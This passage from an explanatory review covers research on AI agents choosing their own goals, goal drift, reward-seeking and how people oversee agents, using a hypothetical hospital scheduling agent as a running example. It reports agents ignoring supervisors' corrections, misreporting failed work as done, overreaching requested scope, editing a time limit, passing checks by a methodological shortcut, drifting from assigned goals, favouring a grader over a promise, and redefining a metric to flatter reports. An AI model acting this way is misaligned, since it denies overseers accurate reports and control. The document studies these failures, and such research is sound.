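To the teammates, the hijacking looked much like a change of goal. A partner that had worked with them for nine missions began to steer somewhere else and kept talking as if nothing had happened. But an attacker supplied the new destination and the deception was part of the attack, whereas an agent that sets itself a new goal might announce it. Each team also faced only one attack, in the last and busiest mission, so the researchers could not tell whether teams would learn to spot a second one, or how much of their trouble came from the extra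 workload.

### Measuring disagreement about goals

Evidence is scarce partly because common test tasks leave no room for disagreement. For example, Attig and colleagues' study of cooperation scales, which also included the chatbot experiment, had 94 students play Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own and give limited hints. Each student played with another person, with an agent whose rules came from human play, and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers did not reveal which partners were human until after the games. Students rated the human partners as the most cooperative and the reinforcement-learning agent as the least.

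Two of the questions, on whether the student and the partner put their own goals aside for each other, worked badly because Hanabi gives both players the same goal. The researchers also dropped a question on whether the agent could recognise that the two players had different approaches, after it gave inconsistent results. The students' ratings of their own contribution differed little between the three partners, at 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6 out of 6. People may therefore be poor judges of how well they are adjusting to a difficult partner.

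The final scale still includes questions on whether the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve and whether it knew enough about the person's goals. Both would be useful in a study of self-set goals, but they measure only people's impressions. A fluent agent could score highly on both while pursuing a different goal from the one it conveyed, so researchers would also need to ask people what the agent's goal is and compare their answers with its actual goal.

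A direct experiment would divide supervisors into three groups and have them work with the same scheduling agent for several weeks. In the first group, the agent would keep its assigned goal throughout. Halfway through, the researchers would secretly assign the agent a different goal in the second group, and the agent would choose a new goal itself in the third. The researchers would record how long people took to notice the change, and how often those in the first group reported a change that had not happened. If people noticed equally quickly in the second and third groups, then much of what psychologists know about faulty and hijacked teammates would apply to agents that set their own goals. If people were slower in the third group, perhaps because a goal that develops from the agent's earlier work resembles that work, supervisors would need a kind of training that no one has yet tested.

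## What AI systems do when nobody gives them a task

Researchers who wanted an AI partner whose goal differed from a person's usually wrote that goal themselves. A few have instead given an agent no goal, left it running and recorded what it did. Their results give the theatre manager some idea of what an agent might take up when its assigned work runs out. The choice depends heavily on which model the agent uses and, over time, on what it has written in its own notes.

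### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien ran agents on six language models, three times each. The standing instructions told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Its only tools let it store memories and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Each run lasted ten cycles, and what the agent wrote at the end of one cycle became its starting note for the next.

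Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set up a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
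| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent started from ant colony behaviour, devised a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it spent the last cycle tracing through the code and listed four bugs. A Gemini agent tried to predict its own behaviour. It forecast that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes about itself. A manager who asks an agent what it will do next could likewise get a confident but wrong forecast.

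Three runs per model is a small sample, but the match between model and pattern is probably not due to chance. If the model made no difference and every run fell into the patterns at the overall rates, three or more of the six models would keep to a single pattern only about 3 per cent of the time. Szeider also used settings that allow little random variation, which makes repeated runs look alike, but Grok 4 had the strictest of those settings and still produced all three patterns. A bigger weakness is that the categories came from the same runs they describe, so someone who doesn't know which model produced which run should sort them again.

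No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running past the end of its session. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent with just a memory and a message box has few ways to misbehave.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT had the coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, control a figure on a simulated island through text commands such as move, jump, pick up and throw. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, but they kept its files, which included a diary of events and a notebook of techniques. Thirteen copies of the agent began with the same files on the same island, and each ran for thirty hours.

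The agents stacked cubes, climbed hills, laid out pictures on the ground, played simplified bowling and basketball, and tested how objects behave. Sometimes they rested and replied with a single full stop to each automatic prompt to continue.

Thirteen agents with identical starts went on to do different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. One agent never stood on a raised platform. It had written in its notebook, under the label "verified", that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its later self not to waste time trying. It spent twenty-five hourly sessions in a row laying out figures, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Its early mistake about jumping seems to have kept it from pursuing a whole class of goals. So a hospital that tests one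 copy of an agent can't be sure what another copy will choose, though it may learn a good deal from reading the other copy's notes.

Another agent made its own measure of success stricter. It had counted a run of fifty juggling catches as a record, then checked the timings and found that the cube had never really been in flight. It withdrew the record and tried again under the stricter rule. The hospital's agent, by contrast, made its definition of a cancelled operation more lenient. When an agent can change its own measure, the score alone doesn't show whether the measure has become stricter or more lenient.

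What the agents did also depended on the model. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, using the coding assistant made by each model's developer, and both groups did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files.

The researchers then gave the Opus agents four set goals, with an hour for each, and compared the agents with thirteen fresh copies with empty notebooks.

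| Set goal | After thirty hours of free activity | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers five cubes high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar, and every agent beat 4 cubes |

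The underlying model was the same in both groups, so the difference had to come from the files. To check this, the researchers deleted single pieces of knowledge from three agents' files. One agent had noted that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. Without that note, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other three scores did not change. Another agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted its mistaken note that it had to throw cubes into place to build a tower.

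Six agents discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this, because an AI coding tool had added the rule while writing the code. An agent that chooses its own activities can therefore gain abilities that earlier tests did not cover. A hospital that let its agent experiment overnight would have good reason to read the notebook and test the agent again in the morning.

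The island also shows what agents may do when they have more freedom than Szeider allowed. In early runs, before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents, some read the source code of their world, and some found other agents' runs and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were subjects in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

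### Whether an instruction to explore is a task

A sceptic could say all these agents did have a task, because people told them to explore. Szeider's instructions describe the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and the island agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored. If the towers and essays only resulted from following such text, they reveal little about how AI systems set their own goals.

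Cloos and colleagues tested part of this objection. They ran five more Opus agents without the curiosity file and reduced their added instructions to where the agent's files were and how to reach the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. The curiosity file therefore probably didn't produce the variety, although five runs could easily miss a moderate effect.

Two other nudges remained in those runs. The notebook's template included instructions to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which may well encourage experiments. Whenever the agent ended its turn, it received an automatic reply, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

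The need for that message supports much of the sceptic's case. The researchers found that the model often finished and waited for a user, and that without hourly resets the agents fell into idle loops after a few hours. Without the prompting, the agent might have done very little. In effect, people told it to stay active and it chose what to do. That choice is the difficult part for a supervisor, since nobody could have predicted a butterfly made of cubes from the words "whatever you want".

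A weaker model depends more on its instructions. Nachkov and colleagues built their task-writing agent on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agent didn't explore the available files unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same one again. Storing the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results. The design also let the agent modify or replace a user's task, which most hospitals wouldn't want a scheduler to do.

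People can also let an agent choose its own tasks but restrict its actions. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts picking its own work when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It may inspect, report, make tools and carry out maintenance that it can undo, but a policy forbids publishing, paying and destructive changes. Setting these limits doesn't require anyone to predict which tasks the agent will choose. However, the agent's freedom is narrow because it draws its tasks from built-in routines, and the evidence is a single overnight session.

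### Choosing goals in a group

The AI Village puts agents on the open internet together. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and a Google account, and all of them share a group chat. The staff usually assign a goal for one to four weeks, but occasionally they let each agent choose its own. *Choose your own goal!* (2025), *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026), all by AI Digest, describe three such weeks.

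| Week | Some of the goals | What the agents finished | When people stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Generative art, a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day, an archive of AI papers, a news service | Six artworks, several interactive timelines and a manual news digest; the bot kept failing | To tell agents to stop waiting around, and to help with one script |
| December 2025 | Philosophical letters to people, an activity dashboard, an empty inbox | The dashboard, the empty inboxes and an 11,000-word guide to managing memory | To explain that supposed computer faults were the agents' own mistakes |
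| February 2026 | An archive of the village, a toolkit for community clean-ups, essays | An interactive history with 487 events, a handbook and dozens of essays | In a comment that corrected a false belief about publishing web pages |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these accounts, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. They are better evidence of what kinds of things happened than of how often they happened.

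The agents were only partly free to choose their goals. In October the organiser asked them to avoid producing documents and spreadsheets, and to stop reporting bugs that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.1 began with a survey of online courses, but by the third day it had dropped that goal and was writing a document on AI ethics and governance, despite the request to avoid documents. In December the organiser suggested clearing the inbox as a side project, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made it their main one. Agents can evidently adopt a suggestion as a "self-set" goal without anyone assigning it.

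Some choices resemble the patterns in Szeider's runs. Claude Opus 4.5 spent the December week writing to people and to other Claude models about consciousness, while GPT-5 spent the October week checking and archiving papers. The matches are loose, partly because the village has only one copy of each model and that copy has months of memories. In its review of 2025, the AI Village project calls its events "existence proofs", meaning that they show what can happen but not how often.

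The best coordination came in February, after the agents had spent several days on separate projects. Claude Opus 4.6 started a log of the village's history, and others joined in. They divided the period among themselves, and each announced which entry numbers it was using to avoid overwriting the others' work. The log grew from 276 events to 487 in two days. Nobody had assigned the goal, but the work was easy to divide and any agent could see whether an entry was missing.

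The same agents were poor at noticing when their work had failed. They believed that several failed uploads had succeeded. They declared every date in the log accurate, and then GPT-5.2 found 34 events with wrong dates. For weeks they had also believed that only administrators could publish their web pages, until one of them found a staff member's comment saying otherwise. In December, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file.

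Human corrections worked quickly but did not always last. When the organiser explained in December that the computer faults were user errors, the two Gemini agents abandoned an elaborate catalogue of "friction" they had been compiling. The organiser had already told the village much the same thing in October.

A group of agents can also disregard its supervisors. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the village as an outside observer while it grew to 27 agents. The agents once spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, they treated the correction as a denial of their shared experience, and one of them later recorded the episode as a formative moment in village history. Their logs recorded the search but gave no evidence that the document existed. In another incident, the agents voted one agent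 out of a game after a technical failure, and they let the vote stand even after an administrator confirmed that the failure was real.

Kozobarich traces part of the trouble to memory. After 40 actions an agent decides what to save to a file, which it later summarises if the file grows too long. In the process, agents tend to keep their conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. Agents with open-ended goals also lack a clear sign that they have finished. When agents were asked to think of uses for a tool that could call on human helpers, within five minutes they had expanded a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, sensor data and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the one before, so a person who approved one small step at a time could end up approving something similar.

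### Whether agents keep an assigned goal

An agent could also end up with a new goal because it stopped pursuing the old one. In 2025, according to AI Village, o3 and GPT-5 often neglected the goals staff assigned them and worked on spreadsheets instead, sometimes for weeks. The newer GPT-5.2 had not done this by the end of the year. Controlled measurements of goal drift, an agent's gradual move away from its assigned goal over a long run, show a similar improvement, with important exceptions.

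An early measurement comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. Their agent managed a simulated investment fund and had an instruction such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pressed it to pursue profit, without ever ordering it to change its goal. The score was

$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e,$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the agent put into suitable stocks when nobody pressed it, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. An agent that went from 80 per cent to 60 per cent would score 0.2, and one that did not fall at all would score 0.

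All four models drifted to some degree. With plain instructions, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic instruction to ignore the competing goal completely reduced drift in every model. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (units of text a model processes). Arike and colleagues found signs that drift grows as models increasingly copy patterns already in their context.

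In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the old GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had each newer model take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some others seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it properly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. If the hospital upgrades its scheduling agent and passes on the old agent's history, the new agent may adopt the old one's changed definition of a cancellation.

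Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the agent's instructions partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first. A manager who edits an agent's instructions should therefore check that its behaviour has changed as well.

Low drift is desirable only when the assigned goal is a good one. In a second simulation, agents decided the order in which emergency room patients were seen, with instructions to put insured patients first. Messages and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on the agents to drift from this goal. Most of the newer models kept following their instructions, so they scored well on this test by ranking patients by insurance while sicker ones waited.

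Values that a model learned in training can also lead it to break instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked through twelve requests under a standing rule while comments in the code argued against it. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs, so a short trial before deployment would have missed this behaviour. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule, which required the check. Grok Code Fast 1, however, gave way to comments that argued against protecting users' privacy. Saebo and colleagues point out that someone with access to the code could exploit this drift by inventing a security concern.

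The most recent results are better for long jobs with a clear product. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours and around a thousand calls to the model, and between 96 and 100 per cent of their work served the task. On large games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell to 91.4 per cent towards the end, but it stayed entirely on its goal. Most of the unplanned work covered features that were approved after the agent wrote the plan, so a supervisor who treated every departure from the plan as drift would have raised many false alarms.

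Summarising can still erase a goal. *GTAGym* (2026) tests agents on missions in a video game. Kimi K3 correctly identified an objective on a rooftop, but after the system compressed its history, it pursued a driving objective instead and later dropped the original from its summary. The same model scored 96.1 per cent for staying on its goal in the game-building test, or 99.3 per cent excluding breaches of procedural rules. Whether an agent keeps its goal seems to depend on the setting as well as the model. An agent may be able to infer its goal from a half-built game, but have no way to recover a mission objective missing from its summary.

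Such figures are hard to compare because every group scores drift in its own way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) found several proposed measures and no accepted criterion. Drift is also limited evidence about self-set goals, because researchers in the trading, triage and coding experiments wrote both the assigned goal and the competing one. They measured whether an agent gives in to somebody else's goal, and an agent that resists every such pressure could still take up referrals when nobody has given it a task.

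### Training that points towards the grader

Training can give a model a goal that nobody intended. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's output. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its company's leadership. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced the same situation, in which they could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.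 A model that ignores its grader should follow the leadership's preference, so any shift towards the grader's preference measures reward-seeking.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
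| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further tests make it less likely that the later version was simply more suggestible. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance of influence between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

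These versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product people used. The late version also broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty is what changed its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also note that models can game such a setup if they recognise it as a test. Some models said they should side with the user because a grader would reward that.

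Pleasing the grader is a goal learned in training, like the habit the scheduler might learn from old timetables. In the hospital, an agent that aims to please whoever reads its monthly report has an incentive to redefine "cancellation" to make the report look better. It has little incentive to write to family doctors unless the letters also make the report look better. The two kinds of change that worry the theatre manager may therefore have different causes, and a better measure of cancellations would do more to prevent the redefinition than to prevent the letters.

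Reward-seeking also complicates the experiments in which agents choose freely. AI Village found that by late 2025 its agents more often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as a day "in this simulation". A model that expects to be graded may pick a project it thinks a grader would like, even when told it can do anything. If so, the choices of Szeider's agents and the island agents reflected partly their own preferences and partly what they expected an examiner to want, and readers can't separate the two from the transcripts alone.

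## Observation of people overseeing agents at work

In the experiments on supervision, researchers chose the task and decided when something would go wrong. Usage records and fieldwork show how people use agents in their own work, where they can decide how closely to watch them. Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. These programmers set the goals themselves, so the evidence is more directly relevant to the theatre manager's blood-test reminders than to the referral letters.

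### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow each Claude Code session from start to finish. It also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Those agents do a wider range of work, but Anthropic could not link their actions into sessions. Claude classified the data, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not check its classifications against the underlying conversations. They tested the classifications on internal data where possible.

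| Measure | Less experience, or simpler work | More experience, or harder work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions that ran with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with about 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Actions with some human involvement, in other companies' agents | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |

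A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Experienced users stopped checking each action but interrupted the agent more often, which Anthropic explains as a change in how they supervise. In its account, a beginner approves every action in advance and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

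The fall from 87 to 67 per cent fits this account, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because researchers checked a sample and found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code also sometimes stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13 per cent it asked about a vague request, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. These questions mostly concern how to do something the user has already requested. A scheduler that is confident referrals are worth pursuing would have no such question to ask the manager.

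Independent data are less favourable to the agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification and that users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns. This is compatible with the earlier finding if agents seldom ask and people interrupt even less often, but in that case the agents' questions can't provide much of the supervision.

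### Closer monitoring or less checking

The rival reading is that experienced users have simply come to check less. An interruption rate can't rule this out, because it depends on how often the agent goes wrong as well as on how closely people watch. Let $p$ be the share of turns in which the agent makes a mistake worth stopping, $d$ the chance that the user notices and interrupts, and $f$ the share of turns interrupted for other reasons. The interruption rate is then

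$$i = pd + f.$$

Leaving $f$ aside, beginners who face mistakes in 10 per cent of turns and catch half of them would produce the observed 5 per cent. Experienced users could reach 9 per cent by catching nine-tenths of the same mistakes, which would mean missing a mistake in 1 per cent of turns. They could also reach it by taking on harder work, with mistakes in 30 per cent of turns, and catching only three-tenths of them, which would mean missing a mistake in 21 per cent of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

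$f$ is not small either. Of the interruptions Claude classified, 32 per cent supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow is paying attention to it but may not be checking whether its work is right.

Refusing a permission prompt also stops the agent. Users refuse about 3 per cent of prompts. If each turn brought five prompts and refusals were independent, a user approving by hand would refuse at least one prompt in about 14 per cent of turns. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off and interrupts 9 per cent of turns might therefore stop the agent less often overall than one who approves by hand.

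To separate the two readings, researchers would have to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty. They could plant mistakes in sessions that run without permission prompts, then record who noticed and how quickly. If experienced users are monitoring, they should catch more of these mistakes than beginners, and catch them before the agent finishes. The experiment with 1,053 developers placed dangerous commands in permission prompts, so it tested approval, not monitoring. Records of which changes people later had to undo would also help, since they would include mistakes that nobody caught at the time.

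### How developers check an agent's work

Studies suggest that developers do much of their checking after the agent has stopped. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 per cent of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. These developers therefore do little live monitoring, though they may still supervise carefully, mostly by looking at results.

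For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. The developers said they rarely watched an agent at work. Instead, they set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with it and reviewed the output. They often took shortcuts in the review. Some treated a sensible plan as proof that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and others skimmed. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that it "looked legit" and shipped it.

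Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Most participants gave their agents small tasks that left little to watch. Developers with longer tasks might monitor more, but they might also rely more on shortcuts because there is more to read.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But of those who carefully reviewed most or all of its code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, which is not significantly different, so reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving actions.

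Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to have other safeguards. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to skip close review. Of this group, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without it, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. These findings rely on developers' own estimates of their habits, and the sample was not representative. Still, if experienced users had replaced approval with something better, those who gave agents more autonomy would probably have had more safeguards.

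Checking results works well for software, because developers can run the code, test it and go back to an earlier version, but it works badly for actions that take effect immediately. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, and gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Sending a referral letter to a family doctor is also irreversible.

### Longer runs and more agents at once

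Newer figures show people delegating far more work than they could watch. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. In one week of June 2026, 28.6 per cent of the OpenAI staff using Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year.

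The median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours on a given day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, because many agents ran in parallel. Watching all of that live in a ten-hour working day would mean following about seven agents at once, so continuous monitoring is implausible for the heaviest users. The figures measure how much work people delegate and don't show how carefully they check the results.

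Permission settings in Anthropic's Claude Code have changed since the February study. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. In August the company began making auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That increase probably reflects the removal of prompts more than any change in how people watch. Under the new default, automatic approval no longer indicates experience or trust, so nobody can repeat the February comparison in the same form.

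If approval fatigue had already made the prompts a formality, experienced users gave up little by turning them off. But that would only show that the old method worked poorly, not that they adopted a better one.

### A result that passed for the wrong reason

Usage records rarely show whether a supervisor could have known that something was wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied this question through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team turns ordinary research tasks into repeatable tests for agents, including Claude Code and Codex.

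Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a person asks for and what an agent does. The agent has to turn the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent built by Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

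They group oversight into three practices. Steering happens beforehand and includes instructions, permissions and agreed plans. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent works. Post-hoc auditing reconstructs afterwards what it did. For any of these to work, they argue, four conditions have to hold:

- **Knowledge:** people understand what the system can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
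- **Observation:** they can see and interpret what it is doing, including the intermediate steps.
- **Control:** they can direct it, for example by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** they can pause, correct or stop it before a mistake spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three, but it is easier to add a pause button than to help someone work out when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders tend to provide ways to intervene while neglecting knowledge and observation.

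In one laboratory test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the permitted range. The team discovered only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

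A supervisor who checked only the result would have approved it and might then have trusted this agent with other flies, where the same shortcut could give a wrong answer. The developers who took passing tests as proof of correct code faced the same risk. The laboratory had time to look further and a reference answer to compare against, but most people delegate a task because they don't already have the answer.

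In a second case, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading logs, but it does require knowing how flies walk.

The plot doesn't show every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate and the code runs without an error, but each label describes the wrong moment. A good visual cue lets an expert catch gross mistakes quickly, but it may also falsely reassure the expert that there are no small ones.

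Reading everything is rarely a practical alternative. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents worked together to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Specifying everything in advance also has drawbacks. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones risked doing the scientific part of the work for it.

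The fieldwork shows how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. The team did not watch agents continuously, so even the case about monitoring describes checks on an analysis rather than a person following an agent live. The fieldwork is also not fully independent of the interviews with developers, since Samir Passi worked on both.

### Blame without control

A person can be officially in charge of an agent even when none of the four conditions is met. Passi and Singh warn that such people become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

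Suppose the referral letters fill a clinic with patients who did not need to be there, and someone with an urgent condition waits too long. An inquiry would find that the hospital's records listed the theatre manager's name beside the agent, and that the manager could have halted the agent at any time and had signed off every monthly report. But the vendor decided what the agent recorded, the hospital's IT department set its permissions, and the reports did not mention referrals, so the manager had no reason to know the letters existed.

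Passi and Singh want to divide the responsibility. Builders should let people click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it. Organisations that use agents should secure access to the relevant logs before anything goes wrong, and give supervisors the time, training and authority to act on what they find. When several parties share responsibility, each can blame the others. The four conditions reduce this risk somewhat, because investigators can ask who was supposed to provide each one. The conditions can also help show that a supervisor was careless. If the report had listed the letters and the manager had not read it, the manager could not fairly complain of being blamed for something outside their control, whatever the legal duties of oversight may be.

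### The referral letters under the four conditions

In all these workplaces, people still chose the goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) divided the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Agents made the other 30 per cent or so of planning decisions. Some of these may have been about how to measure success, but within a job that a person had started.

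Passi and Singh say that users hand over discretion, meaning judgement about how to carry out a task. The agent in the fly experiment abused that discretion, but it was still comparing the flies' speeds, as the team had asked. The AI Village does let agents choose goals in public view, but it is an experiment, and its staff don't need the work done.

Agents in ordinary work sometimes do more than anyone asked. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 10.2 per cent of the episodes, the agent had gone beyond the scope of the request. The count includes only overreach that developers noticed and complained about in the conversation, so it would miss cases like the referral letters, which went unnoticed. Extra changes to code are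 also usually additions to an assigned job, so they only loosely resemble the start of a new project.

The four conditions can still be applied to the hospital:

| Condition | What the manager needs | What happens with the referral letters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know that the agent may start work nobody assigned | The manager thinks of it as a scheduler and expects timetables and reminders |
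| Observation | To see a new kind of activity soon after it begins | The message log contains the letters, but the monthly report covers only cancellations |
| Control | To limit whom the agent may contact, and about what | The permission that lets it write to patients also lets it write to doctors |
| Timely intervention | To stop the letters before doctors act on them | A clinic complains after the patients have already arrived |

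Knowledge fails first, before the agent has written any letters. Nobody expects a scheduler to take up referrals, so nobody restricts its contacts or asks for a report on new activities. The overly broad permission was a failure of control, but it followed from the failure of knowledge, because the hospital had only reminders in mind when it granted the permission.

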